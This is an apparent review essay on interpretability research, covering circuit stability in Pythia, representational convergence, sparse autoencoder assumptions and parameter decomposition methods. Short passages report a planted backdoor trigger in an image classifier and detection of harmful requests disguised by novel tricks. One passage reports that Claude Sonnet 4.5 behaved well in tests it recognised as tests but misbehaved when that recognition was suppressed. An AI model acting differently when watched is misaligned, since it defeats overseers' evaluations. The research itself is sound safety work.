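In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints spanning 300 billion training tokens. They studied four simple tasks, including the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues analysed in GPT-2 small. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched at each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

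Each type of head appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task.

Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function just as a head in a later layer took it up. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

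To test whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues checked each of the three steps that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. For each step, they disabled the heads thought to carry it out and compared the effect with that of disabling every head that could contribute. The heads for the last step, which produce the name, accounted for more than 70% of the full effect, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. These shares stayed stable after the circuit formed and were also high in the larger models.

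A list of important heads can therefore go out of date during training while the description of the algorithm stays correct. But the match between models is only approximate. Pythia-160M has no heads that detect duplicate tokens directly, while the larger models do. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, work against the right name in GPT-2 small but support it in Pythia. Other mechanisms may also contribute, since the scores are not far above 50%. All the models came from one family and learned from the same data, and tasks that small models can do may allow fewer algorithms than harder tasks.

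### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. A bias toward simple solutions also narrows the choice among those that fit the data. This bias has been measured in networks' outputs rather than in their representations, so the evidence supports the third reason only indirectly.

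"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also gives a mathematical argument for why models trained on different kinds of data should learn similar representations. For some training methods, the dot product of two representations depends on how much more often the things they represent occur together than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from the same quantity. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same similarities. In a test with colours, co-occurrence in images and in text gave roughly the same arrangement, which also resembled human perception.

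Huh and colleagues suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how far models trained on them can converge. Images and sentences share only some of their information. For example, no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few captions record the exact shade of a wall.

Under John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, structure repeats across networks because of the world they learn about. Most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. Someone across the room from a tank of gas can use only a few summaries of it, such as temperature and pressure, and not the position of each molecule. The hypothesis is that most things have such summaries, that human concepts largely correspond to them, and that many kinds of learning system will find the same ones. If so, researchers could expect to find familiar concepts inside an unfamiliar network, as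 Wentworth's proposal for retargeting a search requires.

Agreement between networks fits this hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because the agreement could also come from human choices. Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into human concepts, image models learn from what people chose to photograph, and developers copy one another's architectures and datasets. Systems that learned from data people hadn't selected would be a better test. The hypothesis predicts shared concepts rather than shared circuits, so the turnover of attention heads in Pythia doesn't count against it.

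The data can't fully explain why networks learn similar representations, because they don't determine how a network divides a computation between its layers. If we multiply one hidden activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, a linear network computes the same function but has different distances between its hidden vectors. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the training procedure determines this division. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, behaves as if it also penalised large gradients. For certain deep linear networks, the paper proves that the solutions favoured by this penalty have the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even when the networks have different architectures and receive different forms of input.

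*Learning the identity* (2026) studies a related case in which simple networks learn to output their input unchanged. Although every layer could just copy its input, the layers often ended up far from copying, in arrangements that recurred across random initialisations. The paper doesn't prove that SGD reaches the solutions its theory favours, and it leaves open when, in general, the theory predicts the outcome.

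### The same picture from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes only a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the activity of any hidden neuron across all positions forms an image.

The first network produces a picture of a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, and nobody set out to produce a skull. To make the second network, the researchers converted the first into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

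In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to parts such as the skull's eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye and leave the rest recognisable. In the trained network, the hidden patterns were irregular patches, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network handles a single regularity, the symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because separate parts of the picture change together.

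Kumar and colleagues tested the objection that the trained network may be orderly along directions other than its neurons. They plotted its main directions of variation and also moved all the weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways.

The comparison shows that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still have very different internals. It doesn't show that networks trained in the same way differ from one another, because one of the two was evolved. All SGD networks might be disorderly in similar ways. It is also an extreme case, since the trained network had only one picture to reproduce, and making the symmetry reusable would not have helped. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in models that must do many tasks.

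For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two. But a single unreliable mechanism could also fail more often with some words than others, so testing their inference requires looking inside the model. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses the same neurons for several kinds of addition. Kumar and colleagues accept that failures like GPT-3's become rarer as models grow, but argue that the fracture could remain even when behaviour no longer reveals it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) builds on their hypothesis by adding a learned term to the training loss that rewards regular hidden patterns.

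### Many explanations of one network

To decide whether two networks use the same algorithm, we need to know which algorithm each one uses, but even one network can have many candidates. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks in a small XOR network that computed XOR perfectly. There were on average 536 consistent ways to interpret each one as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. The two rival algorithms they tested passed every intervention test at a total of 159 places.

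The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Even choosing the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation.

With so many candidates, a researcher who looks for a particular algorithm in two networks may find it in both, even if the networks have little in common. Claims of universality therefore also need untrained networks as a control.

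The number of explanations fell as the network was trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to four. Adding more gates made no clear difference. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer ways to solve them all, though computing four logic gates is far simpler than what a language model must do.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. But rival explanations of a network may agree on the tested inputs and disagree on others, which would matter to anyone relying on them for safety. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest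 stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

### Comparing networks through their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a way to compare networks without first explaining either one. They want a measure that is practical for large networks and doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs or change when the weights are rearranged in ways that leave the function unchanged. Comparing outputs depends on which inputs are tested, and comparing weights entry by entry can show differences between networks that compute the same function.

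Their measure, tensor similarity, meets all three for networks that use only addition and multiplication. Suppose one network computes (x + y)(x − y) with a single hidden unit, and another computes x² − y² with two. Their weights look different, but both reduce to the same table of coefficients: 1 for x², −1 for y² and 0 for xy. In general, the measure is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over normally distributed random inputs. The researchers calculate it exactly from the weights, without running any inputs. The score is 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's.

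Researchers tested tensor similarity on a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only to inputs with a particular trigger. They trained an image classifier to label any house number with a small black diamond on it as a 9. This worked 96% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was 81%. They then measured how sharply each method separated checkpoints from before and after the change. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a separation of 0.09, while tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an auditor would have to know the trigger already.

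The measure also detected distinct stages in the training of a two-layer language model. It doesn't apply to standard transformers because their softmax and activation functions aren't polynomials, though similar networks without these functions may perform nearly as well.

Two networks can also have a tensor similarity of 1 while using different algorithms, as the two networks for x² − y² do. Two skull networks of this type would score 1 as well if they drew exactly the same picture at every position, however different their hidden layers were. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest applying the measure to separate paths through a network. This would come closer to comparing algorithms, but researchers would first have to decide which paths in one network correspond to which in the other.

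## Methods that assume a form for the activations

To find features that nobody has thought to look for, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most of an SAE's assumptions about those features are visible in its training loss.

### The sparse autoencoder objective

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a code z, which records how active each dictionary entry is, and then rebuilds x from the code:

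z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of activity. In the original version, f is a ReLU. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the main variants. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active entries for each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more entries than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn the threshold that activity must exceed.

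Rebuilding the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions assumes linearity, and the penalty or limit assumes sparsity. The objective also favours features of similar scale. Suppose only one feature is active, with strength a, and the dictionary already contains its direction. Training then minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the strength the SAE records, and the best value is z = a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the SAE records a feature of strength 1 as 0.8 and any feature of strength 0.2 or less as 0. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage, but they keep only the k strongest features, so they can still drop weak ones.

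The remaining assumption is about time. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) treats the penalty as a prior, a statement of which codes are likely before we see the activations. Since the objective adds up one term per token, the prior for a whole text is a product of identical priors for its tokens. The objective therefore treats the features at one token as independent of those at the token before. It also assumes that about as many features are active at the end of a text as at the beginning.

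### Encoders and the concepts they can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of encoder, the part that computes z, adds further assumptions. For example, a ReLU entry is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose two concepts lie along the same direction, one at strength 1 and the other at strength 3, and all other inputs are at 0. An entry that is active at 1 but not at 0 is also active at 3, so no single entry can be active only for the weaker concept.

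| Encoder | Where one entry can be active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | regions bounded by angles | those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | around a learned point | those that are far apart |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and lets the number of active entries vary.

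They first tested the encoders on clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. They scored entries by F1, which is 1 if an entry is active on every point in a concept's cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU entries reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK entries scored rather poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE's best entries scored 1 on both.

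The second test used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders used more entries for clusters with more dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues found similar differences in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and in a vision model with ten classes of image.

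SpaDE's success on the synthetic clusters is unsurprising, because it was designed for the two properties being tested. Each data point also belonged to only one concept. Distance to a learned point is a natural measure in that case, but less so for activations that are sums of many features.

Several entries together can pick out more concepts than one entry can, but not every concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group of ReLU entries can be active together on a concept and nowhere else exactly when the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains it, includes none of the other data. Suppose the activations for dogs lie in the middle of those for other animals. A group of entries can pick out dogs, with each entry excluding the animals on one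 side. But no group can pick out "animals other than dogs", because the convex hull of those animals' activations also contains the dogs.

### Feature splitting

A larger SAE often divides one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. This can happen because SAEs tend to learn combined entries such as "red square" rather than separate entries for colour and shape. It can also happen when a feature's activations lie along a curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries on points around a circle. The entries spread out evenly, each active on its own arc.

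Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest entries. The average penalty Σ|zᵢ| is then 1.27 with four entries, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Four entries are already enough to describe the circle perfectly, but adding more still lowers the penalty. Each further entry lowers it by less, but the reduction applies whenever the circle is active, so it may reduce the average loss more than an entry for a rare feature would.

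Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of active entries is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of entries even for neighbouring activations. A researcher can then no longer tell from the codes that the activations were close together. Something similar happens when an SAE has a separate entry for every pair of word and position, like the SAEs that Zhang and McCoy derived from role and filler structure.

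In feature absorption, a general entry becomes inactive on cases that a more specific entry covers. For example, if the direction for "dog" already includes the direction for "animal", also activating the animal entry on dogs only increases the sparsity penalty, so training leaves that entry inactive on dogs.

Matryoshka SAEs address this by assuming that features form a hierarchy. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest one therefore has to learn general features and can't rely on an entry outside it to represent dogs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in 2025 that this fairly small change had made substantial progress on absorption and composed features.

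SAEs are still not reliable in general, because they can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 entries and the right level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The features had none of the hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to exploit.

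### Adding a prior about time

Lubana and colleagues measured how badly the independence assumption fits language models. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and the activations varied along more dimensions later in a text.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation in two. An attention step builds a predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary SAE encodes the novel part that remains. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE, with the same error on web text, slightly less on stories and slightly more on code. The main gain was that the predictable codes better matched the slowly changing part of the activations, with a CKA similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs.

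In 50 stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable codes were similar for tokens from the same event and much less similar for tokens from different events. Lubana and colleagues also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. The predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the standard SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one.

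Some of this follows from how the method is built, since a mixture of earlier tokens will change slowly whatever the model represents. The result for misleading sentences is harder to explain that way. The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent of one another, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge.

### Blocks and regions for curved features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two good ways for an SAE to represent a curve. It can use a small group of entries that are active along the whole curve, or entries that each cover a short stretch of it. On artificial data with known curves, the first way worked best when about four entries were active per input. With fewer, unrelated curves had to share entries, and with more, many redundant entries were active at each point. SAEs trained on language models mostly produced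 an untidy mixture of the two, which makes a curve hard to recognise from any single entry.

Block-sparse featurizers, introduced by *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), group the entries into blocks and keep only the few blocks whose codes are longest. The length of a two-entry block is √(z₁² + z₂²). On a circle of radius 1, this length is 1 at every point, so a single block can describe the whole circle, and splitting the circle between blocks has no benefit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a version of this for idealised training and adds a penalty that lets each block shrink to the dimension of its feature.

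*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) confirms that blocks recover curved features whole, whereas ordinary SAEs break them up. But features still split across blocks, even when the data contain no correlations. Mixing blocks of different sizes failed because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training. For vision models, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in the images to guide how blocks are learned, and reports that its blocks have more coherent meanings than those of three comparable methods.

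Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up global directions altogether. They model the activations as a collection of up to 32,000 regions, in each of which

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, and the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which activations vary around it. In Llama-3.1-8B, one region covers film genres, and another covers the word "National" in different contexts. In tests of how well methods locate the part of an activation that carries a given variable, the method did better than large SAEs, and on five of eight tasks it beat a strong method trained with labels. Steering toward the centre of a region usually worked better than steering with an SAE entry, often by a factor of about two.

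The regions have their own form of splitting, in which they get narrower as their number grows and a concept such as emotion covers several neighbouring regions. The model also describes an activation mainly by the region it falls in, so it is less able to represent the many simultaneous features that superposition implies.

### Searching Gemma for belief states

A theory of what a network represents lets researchers look for structures more specific than sparse directions. In belief-state theory, for example, beliefs about three hidden states should fill a triangle. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for simplexes (triangles and their counterparts with more corners).

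Levinson first tried the procedure on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. The procedure recovered all five, with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89. For Gemma, Levinson took an existing SAE with 16,384 entries and grouped the entries whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then fitted simplexes to each group's contribution to the activations to find how many corners the simplex needed. Thirteen groups looked promising, eleven with three corners and two with four.

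A triangle alone is weak evidence of a belief. If three entries respond to different kinds of text and are rarely active together, the group's contribution will lie near three corners. A triangle will then fit well, even though the network never represents anything between the corners. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. To rule it out, the test uses the weights that give a point's position between the corners. If these weights are beliefs, they should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the most informative single entry does.

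For comparison, Levinson divided the SAE's entries at random into groups the same sizes as the real clusters. Three of these groups passed the same geometric screening as the real ones, and Levinson ran the later tests on them too.

| Test | Real clusters | Null clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights predict better near the corners | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Weights predict better inside the simplex | 4 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
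| Passed at least one of these | 5 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Steering score | 0.118 to 0.419 (8 tested) | 0.150 to 0.358 |

One caption in the paper says that a null cluster passed the test inside the simplex. This is almost certainly a mistake, because all three null clusters have a p-value of 1.00 in the results below it, and the text and conclusion say that none passed.

Three null clusters are too few to support the contrast between five passes and none, which Levinson treats as the central result. If five passes fell at random among the 16 clusters, all three null clusters would fail 29% of the time. The comparison with single entries is also uneven, because a position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, and these can predict more than a single number can even if neither represents a belief. Comparing the weights with the best pair of entries would be fairer.

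Only one cluster both passed a predictive test and had a positive steering score. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. Near the corners, the weights predicted better than the best single entry for 98% of the tokens tested. The cluster's steering score was the highest of any, and steering worked best between the third and first person. But inside the triangle, where a mixture ought to matter most, the weights predicted worse than a single entry. A language model acting as judge also rarely recognised text from the second-person corner. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary, and they are better evidence that the search is feasible than that Gemma tracks beliefs about grammatical person.

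### From a theory to a test

The same order of work would suit other theories. Researchers would first derive a signature that they wouldn't expect to see if the theory were wrong, and check that their procedure finds it in a network known to have it. They would then search the larger model, run the same search on a null case, and intervene on the results that don't also appear in the null case. Fixing the signature first matters because someone who finds a cluster and then looks for a shape in it will nearly always find one.

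The null case should lack the structure in question and otherwise be as similar as possible. Jerpelea's second control for the planted ring did this well by keeping the eight states and changing only which states could follow which. Levinson's random groups are a weaker control. The entries in the real clusters were chosen because they shared a subspace, so those clusters were always more likely than random groups to have a simple shape. Random groups also can't show whether training produced the geometry. Testing that would require running the same search on an untrained copy of Gemma.

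### What random networks reveal about the scores

One common measure of SAE quality has a serious problem, because it can give similar scores for trained and untrained networks. In this measure, called automatic interpretability, a language model describes each entry from text that activates it, and the score reflects how well the description predicts where else the entry is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. For the larger models, the scores were often similar. They fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

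The random networks' features were easy to describe because most responded to only one or a few tokens. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector, so it preserves some of the structure of the text. The features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers only in trained models. The gap in scores was larger for small models. Trained and random networks therefore differ in ways this score doesn't measure.

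Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They fixed its directions or its encoder at random values, or let each direction move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, the SAEs with limited movement can still learn a good deal, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point.

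The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs, although TopK was by far the best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. One possible reason is that real activations don't have the form that TopK assumes.

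Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model uses. Bhalla and colleagues point out that curved features would produce the same instability. Rotating all 24 entries a few degrees around the circle gives a different dictionary that is just as good. If this explanation is right, the groups of entries that cover a curve should match across two SAEs even when the individual entries don't, which researchers could check.

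### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. It compared probes that use a few SAE entries with ordinary probes on the activations, and focused on conditions where sparse, meaningful inputs ought to help: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text.

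The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods, then choosing the best method on validation data, would improve results. With plentiful, balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average accuracy on new examples fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent gain in the harder conditions either. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

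Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new tricks. A probe on a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

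The probe and the SAE both assume linearity, so these results aren't evidence against it. A single direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. The SAE also assumes that sparsity will lead it to that direction, or to a few directions that could replace it, and this assumption failed. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model. If so, the probe may be combining many concepts, and the SAE could be working as intended.

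### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. It recommends that researchers choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest method first, and develop new methods only when the simple ones fail.

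The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or features that distinguish familiar people and places from unfamiliar ones. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples and training a probe. It also says ambitious reverse engineering should continue as "one bet among several".

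### The case for continuing

SAEs have the least to offer when someone has already thought of the concept, but comparisons with probes mostly test them on such concepts, because a probe needs labelled examples. There are fewer good benchmarks for discovering new concepts, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also match SAEs at exposing faulty datasets.

Bhalla and colleagues argue for better assumptions. They attribute many of the negative results to treating curved features as single directions. Changing a single entry moves the activations off the curve, which would explain why steering with single entries so often fails. Blocks and regions are attempts to fix this, but researchers have tested them much less than standard SAEs, and they may do no better against the kind of strong baseline that made earlier gains disappear. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability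 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, finds that differences in assumptions and evaluation make it hard to draw conclusions about effectiveness.

Other critics object to judging research by tasks. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, warns that when interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is whatever improved the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

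DeepMind's answer is that a task can test understanding directly. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it, or they can use an explanation to predict the effect of an untried intervention. Levinson's test inside the triangle was close to the second kind. Belief-state theory predicted where a mixture should be most informative, and the prediction was wrong for the cluster with the best steering score.

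## Methods that assume a form for the weights, or impose one in training

A sparse autoencoder can learn a single feature for "red square" even when the network computes with colour and shape separately, because its training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. It assumes that the weights are a sum of simple parts, and that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

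In recent versions, each part belongs to one weight matrix and has a read direction **v** and a write direction **u**. Given an activation vector **x**, the part outputs **u** multiplied by the dot product **v** · **x**, so it does nothing when **x** is at right angles to **v**. The whole matrix is

W = Σ **u**_c **v**_cᵀ, summed over the parts c.

There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

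The coloured shapes illustrate the possible benefit of this. Suppose someone proposes one part for each of the four objects. The activations obey red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square, so a read direction that gives zero for three of the objects must also give zero for the fourth. No part can respond only to red squares, and parts for absent objects will interfere. Separate parts for colour and shape avoid this problem.

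### Why parts must be removable in any combination

A good decomposition must meet four requirements. Its parts must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on each input (minimality), and each part should be as simple as possible. Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged.

The last requirement is stricter than a test that removes all the unneeded parts at once. For example, a single weight of 2 turns an input of 1 into an output of 2, and that weight could be decomposed into 2 + 5 − 5. Removing the 5 and the −5 together leaves the output at 2, so the decomposition would pass the joint test. Removing only the −5 changes the output to 7, which exposes the two invented parts.

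Even a lookup table would pass a joint test. In an extreme form of feature splitting, a method could invent a separate part for every training example, each giving the right output by itself, without looking inside the network. These parts give the wrong output once some of the others are switched back on, because their outputs add up. The strict requirement also lets explanations combine, so if one set of parts explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

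### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, then trained the k most important parts to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list APD's main faults. Every part took as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess k in advance, and gradients are often poor estimates of importance.

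Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses the smaller parts described above. Small added networks predict how important each part is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, and a part with g = 0 can have any strength. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high values of g, so a part should count as important only if the network needs it. SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in several toy networks, although one of them was the disputed compressed computation model.

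Random removal can miss the most damaging combinations. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each change an output by 0.01, half of them upward and half downward. Giving them random strengths typically shifts the output by about 0.09, but removing only the downward ones shifts it by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging removals during training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also puts an extra penalty on parts that are needed often, which encourages it to separate unrelated mechanisms that would otherwise share a part.

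### VPD on a small language model

The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 parts. The model needed 9,972 of these at least occasionally, and an average of 205 at each token position.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
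| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the parts together nearly reproduce the model, but the few needed at each position reproduce only a weaker model. This gap looks larger in training shares than in losses, because the last small improvements in loss take most of a model's training. Training directly for the bottom rows could have made them almost perfect, but it would have rewarded passing the joint removal test, which wrong parts can also pass.

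VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number of live parts and the accuracy stayed about the same, while the transcoders they tested used more features as their dictionaries grew. VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reach a given loss, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives.

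The VPD paper argues that parameter decomposition assumes less about a network than transcoders do, because every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights. A transcoder has a different architecture and could compute things the original layer can't. VPD still assumes that simple parts have one read direction and one write direction, and that few are needed at a time. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a principled measure of how simple a part is.

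### What a longer search for failures found

The adversary took only a few steps per batch during training. Bushnaq and colleagues later ran it for more steps and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using KL divergence. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing supposedly unneeded parts can do more damage than replacing the model with one that guesses uniformly at random.

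Complete robustness would be too strict a standard. In superposition, inactive circuits add small errors that mostly cancel, like the 1,000 parts in the example. An adversary that removes only the negative errors will damage the output even if the decomposition is right. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it couldn't tune them to the noise in each text. The large failures occurred even with this restriction, which suggests real faults in the decomposition. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough.

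### Six parts or 150

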